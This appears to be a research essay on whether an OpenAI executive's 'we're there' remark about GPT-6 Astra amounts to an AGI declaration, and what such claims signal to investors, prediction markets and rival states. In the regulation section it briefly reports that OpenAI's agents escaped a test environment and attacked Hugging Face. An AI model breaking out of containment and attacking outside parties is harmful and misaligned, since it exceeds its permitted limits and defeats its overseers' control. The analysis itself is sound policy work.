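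OpenAI also changed its own reported results. Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that a draft sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. OpenAI also changed Astra's published hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, called this "benchmaxxing", meaning that a company reruns a test with small changes until it gets the best possible score. The ARC-AGI-3 change has a fairly innocent explanation. ARC Prize's results include both scores, 98.6% at the maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at the "high" setting, so OpenAI probably just switched to the better run. This doesn't explain the changes to the hallucination rate.

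The evidence supports the claim that Astra is much better than Sol at using computers and learning unfamiliar games, but it doesn't establish that Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, went further, telling Information Age that no definition is stable enough for anyone to make that judgement.

### What other leaders have said

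Leaders of AI companies have talked about AGI in at least four ways. A formal determination would come from a board, an expert panel or a court. A launch claim accompanies a product, as Brockman's did. The other two are forecasts and hedged remarks, which the speaker qualifies or takes back. OpenAI has not announced a formal determination, and most of the other statements on record are hedged remarks or forecasts.

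In late 2024, Sam Altman predicted that OpenAI would reach AGI sooner than most people thought and that "it will matter much less", according to Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, according to Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025). By August he was telling CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025).

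In early 2026, Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces both remarks. Brockman also used the word "spiritual" in September.

Brockman's view, or at least his language, changed quickly. In an interview whose Versolexis transcript was online by April 2026, he said it was "extremely clear" that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. He expected it to be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Less than six months later he said "we're there". The two statements are compatible, since the forecast allowed for an early arrival, but he didn't explain at the briefing what had happened in between to satisfy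 his definition.

The least hedged claim came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. On 6 September he posted "AGI has arrived". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the research company Forrester. Forrester thought Huang's post sounded like marketing, but also criticised independent experts for changing their criteria for AGI whenever AI improves. Business Standard reports that Huang had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, which would place its arrival before Astra.

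Some leaders prefer terms other than "AGI". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he found "AGI" imprecise and preferred "powerful AI". Business Standard reports that in May 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the industry was in the "foothills of the singularity", and that Altman and Elon Musk had also used the word "singularity" by the middle of the year. The singularity is a period in which machines improve technology so fast that people can't predict what comes next, so using the word isn't the same as claiming to have built AGI. Musk had asked a court in 2024 to find that GPT-4 was already AGI, but he was suing OpenAI at the time.

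Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company awarding itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft still had a great deal to lose from a declaration of AGI at that point, and both its view of the technology and OpenAI's matched their financial interests. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*, which summarises a press report from the contract talks, says that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it.

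Chinese executives also talk about AGI, though mostly as a goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point for superintelligence. He was making a forecast about the whole field and didn't claim that Alibaba had built AGI.

### What a speaker gains and risks

The most obvious benefit of claiming to have reached AGI is financial. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term, but said it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve it to keep raising funds. Information Age put OpenAI's value at more than $852 billion and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing of Brockman's remarks was therefore useful to OpenAI, though this doesn't prove that he was thinking of investors.

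OpenAI also had a product to sell. Live Science reports that Astra cost $10 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) for input and $50 for output, two and a half times the price of Sol. Tom's Hardware notes that cheaper models from China, Google and Meta were putting pressure on OpenAI. Customers may accept a price rise more readily for the first AGI than for another upgrade. Claiming AGI could also help OpenAI recruit, since many researchers want to work at whichever laboratory looks furthest ahead.

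Nvidia benefits even if OpenAI doesn't win. If AGI has arrived and runs on Nvidia's chips, every company and government that wants its own AGI has a reason to buy more of those chips.

Regulation could hurt or help OpenAI. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claiming AGI weeks later gave more material to anyone arguing that the government should step in, and Siegler thought the announcement would do nothing to calm the growing backlash against AI. But Pachocki was himself calling for governments to coordinate AI development, and Tom's Hardware suspects that legislation might suit OpenAI by slowing its competitors.

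Later events can also undercut a company's claim to have reached AGI. OpenAI had welcomed everyone to the AGI era, but by the end of September it had abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Altman had told Axios at the time of the earlier launch that progress on safety would probably set the pace from then on. If so, OpenAI may have to withhold its later models.

### Press briefings and prospectuses

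Brockman took little legal risk at the briefing. American law forbids companies to deceive investors even when their shares don't trade on an exchange, but an investor who sues over a remark like his generally has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. "Welcome to the AGI era" also looks like what courts tend to dismiss as "puffery", vague enthusiasm that no reasonable investor would rely on.

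A company that offers shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus for investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over an untrue statement of an important fact in this filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable. The legal safe harbour that protects many corporate forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

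Writing "we believe" would only partly protect a company. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. If OpenAI wrote in a prospectus that it believed Astra to be AGI, its lawyers would want to know which definition it had used, who had applied it and whether anyone senior disagreed, and they would find it awkward to explain Altman's remark about an "irrelevant marketing term".

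Outsiders would therefore learn more from a sentence about AGI in an OpenAI prospectus than they did from the launch. The company could describe AGI as something it has built, as a goal, or only as a source of risk. If it called AGI a goal, investors would learn that OpenAI wasn't prepared to defend in court what its president had told reporters. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, would have to sign the registration statement. Five days after the launch, her post on OpenAI's website, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), introduced Astra as "a major step forward in AI capability".

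### Did OpenAI declare AGI?

People have bet on this question in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Someone therefore has to define the event in advance.

Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, took bets on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2025. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, the answer would be Yes if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announced that it had created AGI. The main source would be official information from OpenAI or its representative, but a consensus of credible reporting would also count. Late in the market's life, a contract that paid a dollar if the answer was Yes cost a tenth of a cent.

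Polymarket then opened a market on the same question with a deadline of 31 December 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* put the chance at 12% in early June, three months before the Astra launch. ClearMarket's analysts also noticed that the market drew on several sources but had no rule for handling conflicts between them.

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* displays a question from the prediction market Kalshi that pays out if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". In April 2026, traders gave this a 15% chance of happening before 2027 and a 44% chance before 2030.

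If the 2025 wording still applies, the Polymarket question is a close call. The case for Yes is that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I think we're there" at an official briefing, and several news outlets reported this as a claim that AGI had arrived. A trader holding No could reply that he was giving a personal opinion, left the decision to his audience, and avoided the question when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. No seems more likely on Kalshi, because anyone using OpenAI as the source to verify the outcome would find a launch page that, according to press reports, makes no such claim.

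Polymarket settles this kind of dispute through UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital currency vote. The market can resolve to Yes at any time, but it can't resolve to No before the deadline. Continued trading after 3 September would therefore mean that Brockman's words had not yet been accepted, not that they had been rejected.

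The law firm Steptoe describes an earlier disagreement between Polymarket and Kalshi, over bets on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, where she danced and mouthed the words but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Polymarket decided that this was a performance, while Kalshi, where traders had staked more than $47 million, read its own rules more conservatively. As with Brockman's remarks at the briefing, nobody disputed what had happened.

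## How much a declaration tells a rival state

Whether or not Greg Brockman's words counted as a declaration of AGI in the prediction markets, there is a good case that they give a rival government no reason to change its estimate of what OpenAI has built. A company that had AGI would want investors and customers to know, and a company that didn't have it would want them to think it did. If both would make the same claim, a listener learns nothing from it.

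### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it proves false. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that cheap talk always allows a "babbling" outcome, in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the facts and the listener ignores them. Sometimes no better outcome is possible, such as when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. An AI company that always wants people to think it has AGI seems to be such a speaker.

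*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker whose interests partly overlap with the listener's. In the model, the speaker reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and talk can convey more as the two sides' interests get closer.

Suppose a system's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company always wants a rival to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. The rival can't trust exact figures, because the company would add 0.1 to each of them, but it can trust a choice between two words. Say the company uses "ordinary" for anything below 0.3 and "AGI" for anything above, and the rival guesses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose system is at exactly 0.3 would like the rival to guess 0.4. Both guesses miss that by 0.25, so the company gains nothing by switching words. A company with a weaker system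 prefers the lower guess, and one with a stronger system prefers the higher. The company therefore has no reason to misuse the word "AGI", but the rival learns only that the system is somewhere between 0.3 and 1. If the company wanted the rival to overestimate the system by 0.25 or more, the rival couldn't trust even the choice between two words.

A declaration of AGI may still tell a rival state something, though probably not much. The case for ignoring such declarations completely assumes that a company always wants everyone to believe it has AGI, and OpenAI's leaders don't quite behave that way. Altman played the term down a few days before Brockman played it up. Claiming AGI can also attract regulators as well as investors.

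A costly signal is an act or statement that a speaker without the claimed quality would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways political leaders can send one. They can tie their hands by making a public threat, so that voters punish them if they back down, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he calls it a puzzle that the logic that rules out bluffing doesn't hold in every real case.

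CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*. The report added costs that fall due later and costs that a sender bears at once but can recover over time. In one of its examples, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. Anthropic lost something it couldn't get back by waiting, so the delay was better evidence of caution than a promise would have been.

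Those signals are about what a speaker intends, while a declaration of AGI is about what a company has. Having to spend or risk something can make either kind of statement more credible, but only if the burden is heavier for speakers who are lying. Building an enormous data centre is very expensive, for example, but it mostly shows that a company expects to need one. OpenAI spent and risked very little on Brockman's remarks at the briefing, and he left himself plenty of room to reinterpret them by calling AGI a spiritual concept.

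### What a declaration does to a 10% belief

Some arithmetic helps here. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a rival state's analysts think there is a 10% chance that a company has AGI. Suppose also that a company with AGI would declare it 80% of the time, and a company without it would declare it anyway 40% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 100 companies would have AGI and 80 of them would declare it, but so would 360 of the 900 companies without it. Only 80 of the 440 declarations would be true, so hearing one should raise the analysts' estimate from 10% to about 18%.

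The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 80% divided by 40%, or 2. The analysts multiply their starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2 and get 2 to 9.

Suppose an expert panel has to verify the declaration. If a verified declaration appears 60% of the time when AGI is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 12.

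| | Company declares alone | Panel verifies the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| True declarations (out of 100 cases with AGI) | 80 | 60 |
| False declarations (out of 900 cases without AGI) | 360 | 45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 12 |
| Rival's belief afterwards | about 18% | about 57% |

Verification reduces the number of declarations from 440 to 105 but makes each one much stronger evidence of AGI. A rival that takes serious measures only when it thinks AGI is more likely than not would act on a verified declaration but never on a company's word alone. The panel would prevent most false claims, but the 45 that remain among the 105 verified declarations would be more dangerous because the rival would act on them.

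A rival's starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. A rival that already put the chance at 40% would reach 57% on the company's word alone, the same level a rival starting at 10% would reach after the panel's finding. Two governments could therefore reason equally well about the same announcement and end up with very different levels of alarm.

AGI also might not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. If the analysts thought there was a one-in-five chance that it would, and that nothing else would, the company's declaration would raise their estimate of the probability of such an advantage from 2% to less than 4%. A verified declaration would raise it to about 11%.

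False claims lower the first ratio. If the analysts conclude from past experience that a company without AGI would declare it 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.33, and a declaration raises their estimate only from 10% to 13%. At 75%, the estimate rises to just under 11%. At 80%, the ratio is 1 and a declaration doesn't change their estimate at all. A claim of AGI is hard to disprove when nobody agrees on a test, but one claim can make another less credible, as when Jensen Huang announced the arrival of AGI in March and again in September.

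A rival also can't treat every declaration as independent evidence. Five independent claims, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 32 and raise a 10% belief to 78%. But Huang's September post came three days after Brockman's briefing, and Huang's company supplied OpenAI's chips, so the post gave analysts hardly any new evidence.

### Would a panel have persuaded foreigners?

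The panel in the October 2025 contract was designed for Microsoft, which might have assigned it a ratio of 12. China probably would not have assigned it the same ratio.

The best argument that a declaration would have told a rival state something is that Microsoft stood to lose money if the panel found that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's technology, so it could have given the panel reasons to reject a weak claim. A foreign analyst could therefore have had some confidence in a positive finding. If Microsoft had publicly accepted the finding, that would have been even better evidence, because companies rarely make false admissions that cost them billions.

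Wolitzky describes a stronger version of the idea, in which two informed speakers can keep each other honest if the listener responds to any disagreement with an action both dislike. He warns that this assumption may not be realistic. A foreign ministry has no obvious way to punish OpenAI and Microsoft for disagreeing about a contract.

However, the panel would have served two American companies in a commercial arrangement. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* presented the panel as an outside check that should reassure consumers. But the panel's members and criteria were still unknown, which would matter more abroad. Foreign analysts would probably not see the evidence, because it would include trade secrets and perhaps information that Washington considered sensitive. They might also suspect Washington of pressing the panel to confirm the declaration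 to intimidate rivals, or to reject it to calm them.

Suspicions like these can make a declaration much weaker evidence. If analysts thought that a verified declaration would appear 20% of the time without AGI, rather than 5%, the ratio would fall from 12 to 3 and their belief would rise only to 25%. If they also thought that Washington would suppress half of the true findings, the ratio would fall to 1.5, lower than for the company's unsupported claim in the original example.

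A panel with foreign members, published criteria and tests that outsiders could repeat would be more convincing to a rival state. But it would also show foreigners a good deal about how the system works and where it fails, and the findings most likely to convince a rival are the ones that a company and its government would least like to share. CSET notes the same conflict between openness for signalling and security.

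### Definitions that outsiders can apply

A measurable definition of AGI could make a declaration easier for a rival state to interpret, because the rival wouldn't have to trust a panel's judgment. Google DeepMind researchers proposed an early scheme, "Levels of AGI", in 2023. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it separates depth, how well a system does particular tasks, from breadth, how many kinds of task it can do. A company using such a scheme would have to report how far its system had got on each, which would tell a rival more than whether the system counts as AGI. The 2026 paper also describes it as surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the research on how to test it in people.

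*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can handle at least as wide a range of mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and at least as well. It uses ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human abilities, including mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and speed. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

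GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their AGI definition listed only those two models, so it had no official score for anything close to GPT-6 Astra.

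A rival state needn't wait for a declaration to assess a model. Hendrycks and colleagues provide a collection of tasks that anyone can try on a model by hand, and testers can add better tests as they appear. A foreign laboratory with access to Astra could calculate the model's score independently. It might find that Astra's improved handling of notes and earlier reasoning, which helped it so much on ARC-AGI-3, still falls short of the lasting memory the definition requires.

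The total depends heavily on how testers combine the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average because it lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because its memory score is zero. A future model with the same memory score and perfect scores in everything else would get 90% from the plain average and zero from the geometric mean, so its maker could claim it was close to AGI while critics claimed it had made no progress.

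Other respectable tests can lead to different conclusions about whether a system is AGI, so a company can choose one that its system passes. Forrester applied criteria it had published in August 2025 and concluded that AGI is here but "just barely competent". Gary Marcus, who helped write the Hendrycks definition, has since turned to ten requirements that he set out in a bet. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, proposes what he calls the Turing-AGI Test.

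None of these tests measures military power, which is the bigger problem for a defence ministry. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures human-level abilities, leaves out physical skills and doesn't directly predict economic effects. A system with poor hearing and no lasting memory could score 60% and still be extremely good at breaking into computer networks. A rival could use the score to help check whether a company's claim was true, but not to judge how much the claim mattered.

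### Making false claims expensive

The 2019 terms of the AGI clause partly solved this problem by making a false declaration risky for OpenAI. If its board had falsely declared AGI, OpenAI could have ended up in a dispute with the investor whose money and computers it needed, with no AGI to make up for it. A rival would therefore have had some reason to take such a vote seriously.

However, the same vote would have freed OpenAI from sharing its newest technology with Microsoft, which gave it a reason to declare AGI whether or not it had achieved it. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have profited from a verified declaration, so nearly all of the declaration's value as evidence would have come from the panel's verification. The April 2026 terms apparently removed both the cost of declaring AGI and the profit from it.

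A deliberate penalty for false declarations could work better. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in communication theory, one where speakers can withhold information but can't lie and one where they can lie freely. Most real speakers are somewhere between the two, and a penalty moves them towards honesty.

Suppose a company that declared AGI had to deposit money, which it would lose if independent testers later rejected the claim. Suppose also that testers would reject 10% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If being believed until the test were worth $5 billion to the company, any deposit above about $5.6 billion would deter it from making a claim it knew was false. A company with real AGI would still expect to gain from declaring if the deposit were below $50 billion. A $10 billion deposit would therefore deter a company that knew its claim was false without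 deterring one that had AGI.

The deposit would have to be very large because a company could gain so much from a false declaration. If convincing people that it had AGI were worth $85 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's reported value, the deposit would have to exceed $94 billion, and few companies could find that much cash. Patell and Guest raise a similar difficulty about American promises not to abuse powerful AI. A sum that looks huge today may look trivial to someone who expects AI to make them much richer. A company that thought it was six months away from AGI might declare early and accept losing the deposit.

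The legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus are probably the closest existing substitute for the deposit, but they protect investors, not foreign governments. There is also no agreed test for AGI, which the deposit would need.

### Planning for the worst

A cautious government might argue that these probabilities are irrelevant, and that if an American AGI could be catastrophic for it, it should prepare even if the company is probably exaggerating.

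A company's declaration of AGI can change a rival state's decisions, though declarations can matter less than they first appear. Suppose a rival could protect its computer networks for $50 billion, and expected to lose $400 billion if it faced an American AGI without that protection. It should buy the protection once it thinks the chance of AGI exceeds 12.5%. If the declaration raised its estimate from 10% to 18%, it would buy the protection instead of waiting.

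If the expected loss were $10 trillion, the rival should have bought the protection long before any declaration. A state that plans for the worst has already acted on the possibility, so an announcement gives it little reason to change its plans. The states most likely to react are those already close to a decision.

How much officials fear a declaration may not match this calculation. CSET warns that officials can misread signals if they lack the context to judge what a technology can do. An official who had never heard of an AI benchmark might take a declaration at face value, while another might dismiss a serious one as advertising.

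### When a company says nothing

A company that was far ahead might prefer not to declare AGI. Publicity would attract thieves and regulators, and the company might gain more by putting the system to work on its own research. If the best-placed companies keep quiet, the result of the earlier calculation can reverse, so that a declaration should lower a rival state's estimate of the probability that the company has AGI.

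Suppose a company with AGI would declare it only 30% of the time, while a company without it would falsely declare it 40% of the time. A declaration should then lower a rival's estimate of the probability that the company has AGI from 10% to about 8%, and silence should raise it to between 11% and 12%. Under the original figures, silence reduced the estimate to less than 4%. Whether silence should reassure a rival therefore depends on what the rival thinks a company with AGI would do.

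Changes in behaviour are easier to interpret than declarations. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western scientists, who had published freely on nuclear fission, had suddenly stopped. He correctly inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, suggest that outsiders look for sudden changes in funding or policy that may mean a laboratory or government knows something about AI that they don't. If a laboratory suddenly seeks and attracts far more money, it has probably found a productive way to spend it. If a government abruptly turns nationalistic about AI research or starts putting unexplained funds into private companies, it may think that a crash programme could achieve AGI.

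They used the same reasoning to conclude in 2020 that no crash programme was yet worthwhile. No AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. That argument no longer works, since Amazon alone planned to put $50 billion into OpenAI. Investors now spend so much on AI that another huge funding round is weak evidence of a secret breakthrough. Analysts would learn more from an action against a company's commercial interests, such as withdrawing a product that was ready to sell. OpenAI did something close to this when it abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though a company can withdraw a model because it is unreliable or because it is powerful.

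If foreigners trusted a panel to judge AGI claims, analysts could learn something from a company's silence. Any company that wanted credit for AGI would apply to the panel, so analysts could assume that a boastful company that didn't apply expected to fail. They still couldn't assume anything about a company that preferred secrecy.

### The announcement in *AI 2027*

States have sources of information besides company statements. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how these might fit together. It is a forecast in story form, based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

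In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release its powerful model, Agent-2. Chinese spies inside the company know what the model can do, though the public doesn't. China steals it in February. The United States responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. All of this happens before OpenBrain has said anything publicly about AGI.

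In the scenario, OpenBrain declares in July that it has achieved AGI, as other American companies start to catch up. It also releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model. Investors pour money into AI start-ups, safety researchers panic and the public is hostile. The scenario describes no Chinese reaction to the announcement.

In August, Chinese leaders consider drastic steps. Some want to try again to steal OpenBrain's models, and others want to move against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips. By then their last spy has told them what Agent-3 can do and how OpenBrain plans to build its successor. They calculate that they are two months behind, and that AI makes their research 10 times as fast and America's 25 times as fast. They know that China has 10% of the world's AI computing power and American companies have 70%, so the gap will probably grow.

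All of that is far more useful to them than the word "AGI". The chip figures suggest how quickly China could catch up, and the spy's report describes a model that OpenBrain hasn't released. The July announcement also came late. In March, OpenBrain built AI that could outperform its best programmers, and by June it was running what the scenario calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

AI 2027 is fiction, so it shows what its writers find plausible, not how Beijing would behave. The Chinese discussions also come a month after OpenBrain's announcement, so the announcement could have added to the pressure. OpenBrain released Agent-3-mini on the same day, and Chinese engineers could presumably have tested it themselves. After that, they would have learned very little about that model from the declaration. They could have learned more about the stronger model that OpenBrain kept back, which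 they had no way to test.

*AI 2027* also gives China unusually good intelligence for most of the story, until American investigators catch its last spy in August. After that, Beijing would have to rely much more on chip counts, released products and whatever OpenBrain chose to say in public.

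## Whether a declaration could become a focal point

A government that believes a company's claim to have AGI is probably false can still act on the claim if it expects other governments or its own officials to act. The claim would then be a focal point, which people can converge on even if it is untrue or none of them thinks it is important.

### What makes a marker focal

The idea of a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reports how small, unscientific samples of people solved coordination puzzles. In one puzzle, each person had to meet someone in New York without agreeing on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Each person expected the other to think of noon, though it is no better for a meeting than 11:40.

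A marker has to be conspicuous, and Schelling thinks uniqueness is just as essential. A couple who lose each other in a department store can meet at the lost and found, but not if the store has several. When he asked people to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, all eleven who chose the house met one another, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

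The marker also has to be common knowledge, so a public declaration could matter more than better evidence that is secret. If a government's spies steal a laboratory's test results, the government's allies don't know what it has learned, and telling them might expose the spies.

Some focal points come from nature, such as a river between two armies, and others from custom, such as meeting at noon. A manufactured focal point is one created by somebody with interests of their own, and it needn't be any weaker for that. In one of Schelling's games, two players win money only if they pick the same letter. The first player proposes R, the letter that pays him best, and the organiser then forbids any more talking. Eight of the nine second players picked R, although it paid them $2 and another letter could have paid them $5. Schelling writes that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their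 signal". The second players had no better way to guess what their partner would do.

OpenAI had a product to sell when it announced the "AGI era", and it probably did not consider that foreign ministries might coordinate around the date. If Schelling is right, ministries that needed a common date could still use that one.

### Two governments and an embargo

Suppose two allied governments, both rivals of the United States, export minerals that American data centres need, and each is considering stopping its exports. If both stop, American AI projects slow down and each government gets a payoff of 4. If only one stops, the projects continue, the United States retaliates, and that government gets a payoff of −6. A government that keeps exporting gets 0. These figures are illustrative.

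If a government thinks its ally will stop exporting with probability *p*, its expected payoff from stopping is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 60%. Both governments stopping is therefore a stable outcome, and so is neither stopping. Which outcome occurs depends on what each government expects the other to do.

In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) uses a similar game in which people should be friendly only if they think the other person is more than two-thirds likely to be friendly. He imagines two islands with the same resources and equally rational inhabitants. People on one island expect friendliness and get 50 each. People on the other expect aggression and get 20 each, and anyone there who alone is friendly gets nothing.

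Suppose each of the two exporting governments thinks there is a 40% chance that its ally will stop exporting this month. Stopping exports then has an expected value of −2, so neither government stops. An American company then declares AGI. Each government thinks its ally may see this as the moment to act, and raises its estimate to 70%. The expected value of stopping rises to +1, so both stop. This could happen even if each government still thought, as before, that there was only a 10% chance that the company had AGI.

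The jump from 40% to 70% needs a reason, and a passing remark might be enough. Schelling describes two people who parachute from a failing plane and have to find each other on the ground. If one of them had idly said earlier that he would head for the highest hill, both would probably go there, even if the other had thought the idea stupid. Similarly, one ally's defence minister might have remarked at a summit that an American announcement of AGI would be the time to act. Officials on both sides would remember this when the announcement came, whether or not they had agreed with him.

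However, a declaration makes a difference only when governments already want to act together but don't quite trust each other to do it. The governments in the example valued a joint embargo at 4. If they had valued it at only 1, each would have needed to be 86% sure that the other would join, and a rise to 70% would have changed nothing. If they had valued it at 14, each would have needed to be only 30% sure, and they would have stopped exporting before the company made its declaration.

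### The weight of public statements

Public statements can also distort how allies judge the technology. *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, explains the mechanism with a model in which people want their estimates to be both accurate and close to everyone else's. Each person has some private information, and everyone sees the same public statement. That shared statement is the best guide to what others will think, so people give it more weight than its accuracy warrants.

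Suppose several allied governments each have secret intelligence about an American system that is four times as precise, in the statistical sense, as the company's public claim. A government that cared only about being right should give the company's claim a weight of 20%. If it cared three times as much about staying in line with its allies as about being right, the model implies a weight of 50%. If the secret intelligence put the system at 50 on some scale of ability and the company put it at 100, the evidence would support an estimate of 60, but the allies would plan for 75.

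Each of these governments is acting reasonably, since it correctly expects the others to rely on the public claim. But together they prepare for a more capable system than the evidence supports.

### Who would need a focal point

Officials within a single government might use a declaration to find out who agrees with them. Schelling makes a similar point about riots. People who want to riot need to start together, because anyone who starts alone is easy to arrest. The police can remove a known leader, but an "incident" that everyone sees can take the leader's place. Officials who favour sabotaging American AI projects might each be afraid to propose it alone, and just after a declaration would be a natural time for all of them to speak up.

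But governments, unlike crowds, have leaders who can call a meeting at any time. In a centralised state such as China, officials are more likely to wait for the top leadership's view than to act on an American company's declaration. Leaders might still set that week's agenda in response to the declaration.

Allied governments need focal points more, because nobody can give orders to all of them. Schelling argues that obvious stopping points influence negotiations even when people can talk freely, as allies can. Each side could always hold out for a little more, so they need a reason to settle at one point and not another. Allies who have argued for months about when to impose an embargo could find it easier to settle on "when somebody declares AGI" than on any date.

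Rivals who want to talk to each other may need a focal point most. Schelling notes that a state may avoid offering to negotiate for fear of seeming too eager. A public event lets two governments meet without either having to ask first.

Some responses don't need a focal point. Levin and Maas describe a government that repeatedly considers whether it could reach AGI quickly by spending enough money. Once it comes to think it could, it may reason that its rival could too, and immediately start a crash programme. Its decision doesn't depend on anyone joining it. A declaration could trigger the programme by persuading the government that AGI is possible, but the declaration would then be serving as evidence rather than as a focal point.

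### How well AGI declarations qualify

Declarations of AGI are conspicuous. Newspapers from India to Australia covered Greg Brockman's remarks in September 2026, so no foreign ministry could plausibly claim to have missed them. Governments also use terms like AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue. Officials who use such terms themselves have more reason to expect other officials to react to them.

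Still, what seems obvious depends on the observer's background. In Schelling's example, only people trained in mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. AGI may be a much less obvious marker in Beijing than in San Francisco. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They add that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were in such a race. An official who doesn't see AGI as a finish line has little reason to expect his colleagues to act when an American company declares that it has built AGI.

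The word AGI does have another quality that Schelling looks for, which is that it suggests a difference in kind. He argues that people settle on outcomes that differ in kind from the alternatives, because at any point on a smooth scale they can ask why they shouldn't go a little further. During the Korean War, both sides could distinguish atomic weapons from all others, but they would have found it much harder to respect a limit on the size of atomic weapons. AI improves by degrees, and one more point on a benchmark is an unconvincing reason to impose an embargo. A declaration of AGI replaces those degrees with a yes or a no, although Sam Altman made it a matter of degree again when he said that AGI was "sort of" here.

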